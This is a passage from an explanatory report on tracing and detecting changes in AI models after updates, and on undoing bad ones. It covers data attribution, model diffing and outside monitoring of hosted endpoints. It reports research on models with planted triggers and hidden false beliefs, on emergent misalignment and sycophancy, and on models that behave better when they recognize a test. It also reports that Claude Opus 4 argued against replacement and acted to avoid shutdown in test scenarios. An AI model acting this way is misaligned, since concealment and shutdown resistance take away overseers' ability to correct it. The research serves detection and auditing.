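If the cause lies in the data, a team may want to know which examples are responsible. Influence functions estimate what would happen if training gave one example slightly more weight, without retraining the model. For a behavior *b* and an example *m*, the estimate is

influence = −∇*b*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓₘ.

∇*b* is the list of *g*s from before, which measure how strongly the behavior depends on each weight. ∇ℓₘ measures how strongly the model's error on the example depends on each weight. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights to reduce that error. *H* measures the curvature of the total error, and its inverse gives more influence to weight changes that would barely increase the error on the rest of the training data. A high score means that learning from the example makes the behavior more likely.

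Paulo and colleagues checked such scores by retraining. They trained a model on bad career advice, and about 45 percent of its answers to test questions were then misaligned. They ranked the training examples by influence, removed a fifth of them, and retrained the model 12 times with different seeds and orderings. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40 percent, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 percent. Removing a random fifth made hardly any difference. The ranking was informative, but the model remained badly misaligned because nearly all of the examples contributed to the misalignment.

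Another method uses less compute. It compares activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* uses it to investigate why OLMo 2 learned during DPO to comply with some harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers measured how activations differed between the new model's harmful answers and the old model's refusals, then looked for training pairs whose chosen and rejected responses differed in a similar way.

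Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked of 378,000 pairs and retraining reduced the harmful behavior by 63 percent. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels on the top-ranked pairs reduced it by 78 percent. Twenty models had written the data, and removing everything from the four worst reduced the behavior by 84 percent. Ranking the whole dataset took about 12 hours on one H100 chip, or $30, compared with 128 hours for a gradient-based method like those above and $500 for having a language model judge every pair. These prices do not include retraining.

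The same method failed on sycophancy in OLMo 3. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of the highest-ranked pairs, and the model stayed just as sycophantic. They had found no clear examples of sycophancy in the data. Training on a random 75,000 pairs reproduced the full effect, so deleting more than 70 percent of the data at random would not have fixed the problem. The cause was the choice of teacher models, which no ranking of individual examples could have isolated.

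*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports a similar failure for several methods. The methods found the harmful examples in a deliberate mixture of harmful and harmless data. But for most of the ordinary habits a model picked up in fine-tuning, removing the top-ranked examples worked no better than removing random ones. One such habit was telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2 percent of the training documents contained the relevant words, yet removing 10 percent of the documents did not make the model say this less often.

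Behavior changes are harder still to trace in reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training data as it learns. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behavior with a known cause in a small model. Early in training, a hidden bonus rewarded the nonsense word "QZXBT" in responses to prompts that contained "frobnitz". Nautiyal then tested whether attribution methods could find the responses that had earned the bonus.

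About 40 percent of the responses the methods selected were correct, compared with about 9 percent expected by chance, but ranking training steps by the size of the weight change, without considering the behavior, did about as well. The methods had found the steps in which the model learned something. Within those steps, none of them was noticeably better than chance at selecting the correct responses, partly because they gave every response in a step the same score. When Nautiyal scored responses separately, the results differed between training runs, and one result reversed with a new sample of responses from the same checkpoint.

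In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the rewarded responses reduced the behavior by 15 to 35 percentage points across three runs, while retraining without the same number of other responses had no effect. Nautiyal's model had only 1.5 billion parameters, so the methods may work better on larger models. But for a company that trains on live feedback, as Cursor does, the conversations these methods identify are only possible causes of a behavior change.

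### Comparing two versions from the inside

Model diffing compares the old and new versions of a model instead of starting from the training data. The team runs the same texts through both versions and records the activations. A smaller network, such as a sparse autoencoder or a crosscoder, breaks these into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognizable concept, such as sarcasm. The team looks for features that are much more active in one version. It can then strengthen or weaken one of these features while the model runs, which is called steering, to see whether the behavior changes.

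In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models trained on harmful data and found that features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation had become stronger. Strengthening a single feature in a normal model made up to 62 percent of its answers misaligned, and steering a misaligned model brought it back almost to normal, so these features were part of the mechanism behind the misalignment. The method doesn't show which training examples had strengthened them.

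Several papers test diffing on models with planted changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method reliably found the features responsible for the changes in ten such models, which had learned things such as false facts or a secret word.

A harder test used a model that researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as that they favor recipes with chocolate, and then trained to hide those beliefs. Some teams of human investigators had spent tens of hours on a model of this kind without working out what was wrong with it. Kocher, West and colleagues (*Diff Mining*, 2026) looked for the beliefs by comparing only the scores that the old and new versions gave to each possible next token. At each position in a set of ordinary texts, they listed the tokens whose scores had risen most, then counted how often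 each token was listed. "Kotlin", a programming language, and "chocolate" ranked near the top.

One pass found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, so a team that found nothing could still have missed two thirds of the changes. Kocher and colleagues suggest using 1,000 texts and 30 positions in each, which is very little work for a company with its own chips. The result depends on the texts as well as the model: Spanish and other multilingual texts revealed a belief about Spanish answers that did not appear with ordinary web text.

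Diffing may also work less well on real updates than on planted changes. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) shows that a planted behavior can be easier or harder to find depending on how researchers trained the test model and generated its data. A real update may change hundreds of things at once, most of them intended.

For some purposes, a team may not need to look inside the models. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model read both versions' outputs and describe the differences. This worked about as well as a method based on internal features, and it would probably have caught the goblins.

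### Whether tracing can keep up with releases

OpenAI first measured goblin mentions in November 2025 and retired the Nerdy personality about four months later. A model updated every five hours would have gone through nearly 600 versions in that time. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since OpenAI was not worried about goblins in November and might have found the cause faster if it had been. But goblins are also unusually easy to trace, because a word search can count them, while it can't count instances of bad advice.

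The methods also differ in speed. A reward audit, a comparison of next-token scores, or Goodfire's ranking could finish within a five-hour cycle, since a dozen chips could do the ranking's 12 hours of work in about an hour. But these methods only identify possible causes, and confirming one by retraining takes days or weeks. A company on a fast cycle would have to act on a guess or keep releasing new versions while it waited for confirmation.

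To trace a fault to a particular five-hour step, a company would also need to keep that step's conversations, rewards and starting checkpoint. Nautiyal's training logs contained codes derived from the model's responses but not the text, so part of the analysis required generating new responses.

Slower releases don't solve the problem if the company starts training the next version before it understands the last one, as happened with GPT-5.5. OpenAI's instruction to Codex quickly suppressed the goblins but left the tendency in the weights. Users could get the goblins back by deleting the instruction, and OpenAI published the command for doing so.

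A company could save time by checking the data before training. Goodfire's researchers run a preference dataset through the existing model and use its internal features to predict which behaviors training will strengthen. The predictions accounted for about 90 percent of the variation across behaviors in what the model learned. Using OLMo's data, the researchers found that training would make the model praise nonsensical questions about physics, a behavior that general tests of sycophancy had missed. They could only partly reduce this behavior and a tendency to invent web links.

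Goodfire has so far demonstrated this on fixed datasets and plans to extend it to models that learn as they run. A company with a five-hour update cycle like Cursor's would have to collect, check and train on the data within that time.

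## Whether outsiders can detect a silent change

OpenAI could investigate the goblins because it had the training data, rewards and saved checkpoints. A regulator, or a school that builds an app on a hosted model, has only the model's responses. How much outsiders can learn from those responses affects how far they can rely on a company's update policy. A customer who pins a version depends on the provider not to change it, and a release gate protects the public only if the company serves the model that passed.

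### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In mid-2023, many users believed that GPT-4 had become worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. It tested each version on 500 questions about whether a number was prime, 100 sensitive questions, 50 easy programming problems and 467 visual puzzles. The study measured how much an update could alter a model's behavior, but it didn't catch a silent change, because OpenAI offered the versions as separate snapshots.

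In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's score on the prime numbers fell from 97.6 percent in March to 2.4 percent in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4 to 86.8 percent. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but GPT-4's average response shrank from 821 characters in March to fewer than four in June, usually just "No". In March, GPT-3.5 tended to write "No" first and then reason its way to the right conclusion, which counted as a wrong answer. By June it reasoned first.

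All 500 numbers were prime, so always answering "prime" would have scored 100 percent and always answering "not prime" would have scored zero, regardless of mathematical ability. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, therefore tested the same four snapshots on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called them prime, and the June version almost always called them composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. Even GPT-4's long March answers usually listed the possible divisors without trying them. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four snapshots were equally bad at the task and that the update had changed only which answer they tended to guess.

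Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to the test. On the revised test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84 percent in March to 51 percent in June. If half the numbers were composite and the scores on primes stayed the same, the March version got about 70 percent of the composites right. That is much better than Narayanan and Kapoor found, perhaps because their test left out composites with a factor below 30, which are the easy ones. The revised figures are consistent with some real loss of skill, but a much smaller one than the fall from 97.6 to 2.4 percent suggested.

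Narayanan and Kapoor mainly objected that people had confused behavior with capability. A capability is something a model can do with a suitable prompt, and its behavior is what it does with the prompt it gets. Fine-tuning can easily change the behavior and leave the capability in place. The programming results have the same problem. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as submitted fell from 52 to 10 percent, probably in part because the June version put formatting marks around its code. In the first version of the paper, Chen and colleagues did not check how many programs would have worked without the marks. When they removed the extra text for the revision, far more of GPT-4's June programs passed.

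The marks will break software that runs the model's output automatically, though a person can delete them in a second. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such drift makes it hard to build reliable products. Other changes were improvements, such as the fall from 21 to 5 percent in the share of sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered directly when it should have refused. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

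### Comparing two sets of responses

A tester can check whether a model has changed without grading its answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a comparison of two distributions. Let *P* be the distribution of the model's responses to a set of prompts at one time, and *Q* the distribution at a later time. The tester samples responses from each and tests whether *P* = *Q*. The earlier sample can also come from a trusted copy of the model rather than the service itself.

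Since an unchanged model often words the same answer differently, the tester can't simply look for new wording. Gao and colleagues line up two responses and count the positions where both have the same token. The distance between the two samples is

*A* + *B* − 2*C*,

where *A* is the average number of matches between two earlier responses, *B* the average between two later ones, and *C* the average between an earlier and a later one. If the model has not changed, all three are about equal and the distance is close to zero.

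Suppose a model answers a question with "yes" 80 percent of the time and "no" 20 percent of the time, and an update makes the two equally likely. Two answers from the old model match 68 percent of the time. Two answers from the new model match 50 percent of the time, as do one answer from each. The distance between the two versions is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50, or 0.18. The tester then works out how often two samples from the same model would be at least that far apart by chance.

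Gao and colleagues tried this on open models after reducing their numerical precision (quantization) or adding a hidden statistical pattern to their text (watermarking). They used 25 prompts and an average of ten responses to each. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the test typically caught an altered model about three times in four (median power 77.4 percent). It caught the mildest reduction in precision much less often. It also caught fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

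They then tested 31 endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each endpoint was one model served by one company. Eleven gave responses that differed from those of Meta's published weights. One Llama model served by Perplexity differed from Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each test cost less than a dollar.

Anyone can download Llama's weights and produce trustworthy responses for comparison, but a closed model can only be compared with what the same service returned earlier. A tester can then show that the service has changed since the first sample, but not that it ever matched the model in the company's safety report. Passing the test does not prove that the model is unchanged, either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to companies that resell access to well-known models, cautions that a pass covers only the prompts in the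 sample. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites a finding by Cai and colleagues that tests of this kind are unreliable when a provider substitutes a very similar model.

### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Running Model Equality Testing every hour for a year would cost $146 per endpoint at the prices of GPT-4.1. That is affordable for one model but expensive for hundreds. The log-probability tracking method of Chauvin and colleagues costs about a thousandth as much. It uses an option that some APIs offer, which returns the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens along with the token that the model picked. The method has five steps:

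1. Send the endpoint the single letter "x" and request one token of output, with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens (between 5 and 20 of them, depending on the provider).
2. Repeat the request to get a first set of responses. The values fluctuate a little even if nothing has changed, partly because servers process requests in groups and on different chips.
3. Collect a second set of the same size later.
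4. Average each token's log probability within each set, and take the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages.
5. Check whether a difference that large could have arisen by chance.

The mean absolute difference is

*S* = ( |*a*₁ − *b*₁| + |*a*₂ − *b*₂| + … + |*a*ₙ − *b*ₙ| ) / *n*,

where *a*₁ is the first token's average in the earlier set, *b*₁ is its average in the later set, and *n* is the number of tokens. If three tokens average −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 in the first set and −0.6, −1.0 and −3.0 in the second, then *S* is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0)/3, or 0.1.

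The last step is a permutation test. The tester pools the two sets of responses, splits them at random into two groups of the same size, and recalculates *S*. After a thousand shuffles, the tester counts how many gave an *S* of at least 0.1. If the model has not changed, it makes no difference which set a response came from, so the real *S* should look like the shuffled ones. If only three shuffles in a thousand reach 0.1, chance is an unlikely explanation for the real *S*.

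A single-letter prompt is enough to detect a change because fine-tuning and quantization usually alter nearly all of a model's weights. An update meant to improve legal advice, for example, also slightly changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow "x".

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. They made the versions by fine-tuning, sometimes on as little as one conversation, by deleting weights, or by adding random noise. The detection score in the table is the chance that a method gives a higher reading for a changed model than for an unchanged one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

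| Method | Detection score | Yearly cost of hourly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for the top two scores overlap, so the difference in cost is more certain than the difference in overall accuracy. Log-probability tracking was clearly better at finding very small changes. It reliably detected the loss of about one weight in 1,000, whereas the algebra questions could reliably detect a loss only when it reached about one in 16, and Model Equality Testing only when it reached half. All three methods had trouble detecting small adapters, which change a model far less than ordinary fine-tuning does.

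Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 commercial endpoints hourly and found 37 suspected changes. They had no confirmed cases to check their results against, so they set a strict threshold, counting a change only if *S* exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. When they asked some of the providers about the earlier cases, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

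Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because most of the endpoints served such models. But the rates also differed. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had three changes in about 11 endpoint-years of tracking, or 0.3 per endpoint per year. The other seven providers, which mainly host open models, had 34 in about 31 endpoint-years, or 1.1 per endpoint per year. OpenAI had none on 19 endpoints. This suggests that some companies keep their named versions stable, and that a customer can get less stable service from a company that hosts open models, even though the weights are public.

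The method works best when a model stays the same for days between updates. Chauvin and colleagues compared each day's 24 hourly readings with the next day's. If a provider updated a model every five hours, each day's readings would mix about five checkpoints, and the frequent updates would also raise the recent average that a new change has to exceed. Frequent small updates could therefore pass without an alarm. A tester could sample more often at little cost, but would then get an alarm every few hours without knowing which ones mattered.

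### Prompts with two equally likely answers

Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities. In February 2026, they published a second method that needs only the text of the responses. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the response.

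At temperature *T*, the setting that controls randomness, the chance that the model picks the first of two such tokens is

1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*)),

where *d* is the difference between the two scores that the model gives them. With a perfect tie, *d* is 0 and the chance is 50 percent. Suppose an update raises *d* to 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the chance rises only to 51 percent, which would take thousands of responses to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it jumps to 99 percent. A tiny change in the weights thus turns a model that alternates between two answers into one that nearly always gives the same answer. If one token is far ahead to begin with, a low temperature has the opposite effect and hides the change.

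The tester finds border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each at a temperature of 0 and keeping those that get more than one answer. Rounding and variation between servers make exact ties fairly common, though in theory they should be almost impossible. With up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint, Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on about three quarters of 131 endpoints.

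The tester then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference. Each later check collects three answers per input. An unchanged model that picks between two tied tokens at random will give the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time, so testing a single input would cause many false alarms. This will happen on all five inputs only about once in a thousand checks.

On the altered open models, this method had a detection score of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year. The best competing method that also used only text scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year. In a 23-day trial on 53 commercial endpoints, the cheaper method found eight lasting changes. The public changelog of the provider Together AI confirmed that one of these changes occurred on January 29, 2026, when the company redirected a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-parameter one. This is good evidence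 that the method detects real changes, but it also means that at least one of the eight was not silent, because customers could have read about it in the changelog.

A border input usually works for only one model, and an update may break the tie between that model's top outputs, so the tester has to look for new prompts after each change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this search by using one fixed set of ordinary prompts for all endpoints.

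### Whether the change made behavior worse

All of these methods detect a change in a model's output, which may be good, bad or trivial. In one of the 37 cases that Chauvin and colleagues flagged, the tokens in the response had changed but their probabilities had not. The likely cause was a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between endpoints accounted for only about 39 percent of the variation in the difference between their scores on programming tasks.

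To learn whether an update made a model's behavior worse, a tester has to choose a behavior and measure it before and after. Kaplan designed a test for drift in a model's disposition, or stable tendencies, such as whether it accepts being shut down. One part of the test covers self-interest, with 30 questions, each worded six ways, about whether the model would take money, access or influence that its task does not require. A second language model sorts the answers. Drift is the difference between two versions in the percentage of aligned answers, which here are those in which the model declines.

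Before looking for drift, Kaplan measured how much the results vary without it. Each of 40 model configurations answered every question twice. The two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points on self-interest. The 95 percent confidence interval wrongly indicated a difference in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

Kaplan also calculated the smallest drift that the test would detect 80 percent of the time. For Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on, it was about 3 points on self-interest. For the same model with reasoning off, and for Llama 3.1 8B, it was between 6.5 and 11 points, because their answers varied more. Halving these figures would take four times as many questions. Using a more accurate model to sort the answers would barely help, since sorting errors caused only 2 to 16 percent of the variability.

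With this precision, the test could detect a drop of several points that built up over a week of small updates, but it could not identify the update where the decline began.

Kaplan's experiments with harmful medical advice measured how much drift reasoning can hide. Compared with training on correct advice alone, training Qwen on only harmful advice lowered its share of aligned answers on self-interest by 43 points with reasoning off and 12 points with it on. When three quarters of the advice was harmful, the drops were 30 points and about 1 point, the second too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate run, 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to reduce the drop from 21 points to 5. A tester therefore has to try both settings, which is possible only if the provider lets customers switch reasoning off.

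In an earlier trial of seven tendencies, the overall score did not change even though the model had become more self-interested. An outsider who tracked only a general safety score would have missed the shift.

Both models in these experiments were small and open, and Kaplan caused the drift deliberately. The questions also looked like test questions, so a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test could pass. Errors in sorting the answers mostly cancel out if the sorting model stays the same between the two measurements. A hosted model could change in that time, which is a reason to use one with downloadable weights, as Kaplan did.

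Over 13 months, Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked commercial models from several providers how much they would invest in the same startup pitch, changing only the founder's university and a name that hinted at gender and origin. Of the four models tested in September 2025, only one was still available in the same way under the same name a year later. It still favored founders from elite universities, but the premium had shrunk by about a fifth, and the model's overall pattern of bias had changed significantly. Yet New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year.

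Saved responses are a poor substitute for access to the old model. Facchini could compare the two years because the 2025 test included the right questions. If a new concern arises in 2027, such as bias against older founders, the answers saved in 2025 will help only if they happen to cover it. A company with a frozen baseline can test the old version for the new concern, but outsiders can do so only while the provider keeps that version available.

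### ChatGPT-5 in August and October

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a study of delusional conversations, reports the most dramatic change under one model name. It builds on SpiralBench, a test in which one language model plays a suggestible user and another responds as the assistant for 20 turns. A grader marks harmful behaviors, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and helpful ones, such as pushing back or suggesting professional help.

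SpiralBench tested ChatGPT-5 through the API in mid-August 2025, shortly after its launch. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in early October with the same model name and 14 of the same opening messages. The model showed about ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior in August, and roughly the reverse in October.

Fourteen conversations are a small sample, but chance is unlikely to reverse a tenfold difference. The simulated user was also a hosted model, so the test itself might have changed, but this is less likely because ChatGPT-4o got about the same results in both months. The remaining explanation is that OpenAI had changed the model behind the name, or something around the model.

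The name gpt-5-chat-latest was an alias that, according to OpenAI's documentation, pointed to the version of GPT-5 then used in ChatGPT, so customers had reason to expect changes. OpenAI's October update to how GPT-5 Instant responds to people in distress would fit the direction of the reversal. Kirgis and colleagues may have run their tests before that update, but they could not tell because the responses did not include version numbers.

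The change was probably an improvement, but anyone who relied on the August results in October would have been badly wrong about the model. A change for the worse would have been just as hard to trace.

### What outsiders cannot see

None of these methods identifies the cause of a change. New weights, a revised system prompt, different chips and a faulty server can all shift the same probabilities. An outsider can sometimes narrow down the cause, for example by comparing hosts of the same open model. If the model changes at only one host, that host is probably responsible. When only one company serves a closed model, outsiders can't make this comparison and have to ask the company what changed.

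Company documents fill few of these gaps. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to check that the model answering their requests was the one that had produced those results. Only two published a list of which snapshot each alias currently pointed to. Six companies' terms of service restricted benchmarking or banned some competitive uses in ways that could discourage outside tests.

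A provider that wanted to hide a change could also recognize the test. An hourly request containing only the letter "x" is easy to spot, and the provider could answer it with stored copies of old responses. Chauvin and colleagues consider this risky for the provider, because other prompts would reveal the inconsistency. Providers can also block a method unintentionally. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ended one-token tests there, although they still worked on OpenAI's own API.

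Chat apps are harder to test than APIs. They usually offer no log probabilities or temperature setting, and the company can change the system prompt, the router and the safety filters without touching the API. Kirgis and colleagues had research assistants copy messages into ChatGPT by hand for 28 conversations, or 560 turns. In the app, ChatGPT-4o referred the simulated user to outside help about 40 times as often as it did through the API, and it showed a little over half as much harmful behavior. An outsider who monitored only the API would have had a poor picture of what most people were using.

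Outside events can also change a chatbot's answers. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked how models scored political questions in the weeks before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Every model's scores differed more from one day to the next than between two runs on the same day. The election period may have increased this drift, so a tester who saw only the scores could not have told whether an update caused it.

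## Whether an update can be undone

Frequent updates are less risky if a company can easily reverse a bad one. But a rollback restores only the parts of the service that the company saved. It doesn't undo what the newer version wrote, what other models learned from its outputs, or what people did on its advice.

### Five days in April 2025

OpenAI began releasing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday. It watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the faulty weights for almost five days.

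A company can replace a system prompt without reloading the model. To replace the weights, it has to load a very large file into the memory of every server that runs the model, while people keep using the service. OpenAI says the rollback took a day because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Suppose a company has 1,000 servers and can spare only 50 at a time. If each batch takes an hour to empty, reload and check, the switch takes 20 hours.

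The patch was faster than the rollback but less complete. An instruction not to flatter leaves the tendency in the weights, so the model may still flatter users when the instruction is too weak or doesn't quite fit the conversation. A hurried instruction can also cause a regression, as Anthropic's length limit did in Claude Code. A patch is therefore most useful for limiting harm during the hours a rollback takes.

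According to OpenAI, the April update was meant to make GPT-4o better at science and mathematics problems. The rollback removed any such gains along with the flattery.

About six weeks later, OpenAI rolled back a snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, that it had deployed less than a week earlier to improve the length of responses. Its automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI was already counting those flags, but none of its launch tests in April had measured sycophancy.

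### What stays behind

Reinstalling old weights doesn't change ChatGPT's memories, which OpenAI keeps in each user's account along with chats and settings. The April update also changed when GPT-4o saved memories, and OpenAI doesn't mention reviewing the ones saved that week in its account of the rollback. If the flattering version had saved a note calling a user's plan to quit work "brilliant," the restored version could read that note before its next answer. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but it has no evidence that memory broadly increases it.

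Old conversations can cause the same problem, because a model that continues one reads the flattery already in it. To clean up after a rollback, a company would need to know which model version wrote each memory and message.

*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similarly incomplete rollback in software for simulated robots. When the software restored a skill's old weights, it didn't rebuild the record of the skill's best past performance, so the record could still refer to the version that had just been removed.

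Customers' prompts and code may also no longer suit the old version. Claude models from version 4.7 on reject any temperature other than the default, so developers who used a different one have to delete that setting when they switch. If they later return to Opus 4.6 without restoring it, the old model may behave differently than before. Anthropic removed the setting for all models in the API version dated October 21, 2026, so developers who have adopted that version would also have to go back to an earlier one.

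Rolling back a model can also fail to undo a regression if a prompt caused it. Anthropic's length instruction, written for Opus 4.7, made Opus 4.6 worse too, so a team that went back to Opus 4.6 but kept the new prompt would still have had the regression.

The withdrawn version's outputs may already be in the training data for the next model. GPT-5.5, for example, learned the goblin habit because it was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. Rolling back the deployed model doesn't remove those outputs from the training data or stop a training run that has already started.

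Atreja, White and colleagues (2026), in *Pioneer Agent*, simulated what happens when a company keeps training a model on unfiltered records. Some records contained the model's uncorrected mistakes, and others contained wrong corrections by people. One model's accuracy on math problems fell from 71.6 to 62.6 percent after the first round of training and was still only 64.7 percent after the third. The simulation doesn't show how much of the damage came from the model's own mistakes. If a company restored the first version but left those records in its dataset, the next round could cause the same damage.

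A rollback discards more work when each update builds on the last. Suppose a fault enters at the tenth checkpoint and the company notices it at the thirtieth. Returning to the ninth removes the fault but also discards the 20 updates that followed it, or about four days of training at one update every five hours.

Atreja and colleagues avoid this by training every new version from the same base model. The current dataset then determines how the model behaves, apart from randomness in training, so the team can remove the bad examples and retrain. Their small models train in 2 to 30 minutes. The method is much less practical when one round takes a day or more, as it did for Han and colleagues.

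A company can't recall weights it has published. Anyone who downloaded OpenAI's gpt-oss models in August 2025 can keep running them. If OpenAI found a serious fault, it could publish a corrected version, but it couldn't replace the copies on other people's machines.

The world may also have changed since the company last used the old version. Qin and colleagues point out that a robot's restored skill may no longer suit its surroundings. Restoring the old version doesn't recall an email that an agent has already sent, and someone who quit a job on a chatbot's advice may not get the job back.

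### How GPT-4o left, returned and left again

Users may resist losing a version they like. This happened when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

| Date | What happened to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | OpenAI begins replacing it with GPT-5 in ChatGPT |
| August 8, 2025 | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promises to bring it back for Plus subscribers |
| August 9–10, 2025 | It returns for Plus subscribers who turn on a setting for older models |
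| August 12, 2025 | It returns to the main model menu for all paying users |
| January 29, 2026 | OpenAI announces its retirement from ChatGPT |
| February 13, 2026 | OpenAI retires it from ChatGPT, with an exception for business and education customers |
| April 3, 2026 | That exception, for customized versions of ChatGPT, ends |
| January 14, 2027 | OpenAI plans to shut down the dated API snapshots from August and November 2024 |

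The first removal had no transition period. The older models disappeared from a user's account as soon as it received GPT-5, and existing conversations opened in the new model (Willison, 2025). The change broke workflows that people had carefully built, and some users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*.

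The router that chose between GPT-5's models was broken for part of the first day, and Altman said in a statement quoted by Willison that this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Because the older models were gone, users could not switch back to them while OpenAI fixed the router.

OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in two steps, as described in Thurrott's *ChatGPT’s Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls*. OpenAI later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming off GPT-4o, and preferred its warmth and conversational style. *Save GPT-4o*, a petition to OpenAI to publish the model's weights, calls the model a source of comfort and a friend to many.

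Users' attachment to a model can make it harder to roll back an update, just as it can make it harder to replace the model. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for about 15 months when OpenAI first removed it, long enough for people to build habits around it. The sycophantic update had been live for only a few days when OpenAI rolled it back, so few people could have come to depend on it. If OpenAI had discovered the flattery after six months, restoring the earlier version would have taken away a personality that many users knew and liked.

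When GPT-4o returned, Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. In January 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice before removing the model. It said only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

According to the petition, ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5 models, and free users couldn't choose GPT-4o at all. The restriction on free users makes the 0.1 percent figure a poor measure of demand. If 5 percent of users paid, for example, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who had the choice.

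Publishing GPT-4o's weights would let people keep the model for as long as they liked. It would also prevent OpenAI from fully withdrawing the model, even if someone later found a serious fault.

### Keeping the weights and keeping the service

In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models it uses significantly internally, for at least as long as the company exists. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, said this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs, but that labs still needed practical ways to give people access to old models.

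One of Anthropic's reasons is a safety risk. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, and it behaved in misaligned ways when it had no other way to avoid shutdown. Anthropic hopes to reduce this risk partly through training and partly by retiring models in ways they are less likely to object to.

Storing a model is much easier than running it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk drive. To answer requests, a company would have to load those weights into at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and it would need far more to serve many users. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves.

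A preserved model may therefore be no use for a rollback. Anthropic's preservation pledge covers Claude Sonnet 4.5, but requests to that model have failed since November 30, 2026. A customer who finds a regression in the replacement model in December can't switch back to Sonnet 4.5.

Claude Opus 3 is an exception. Anthropic retired it on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to paying users of the Claude apps and, on request, through the API. Anthropic doesn't promise the same for other models in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

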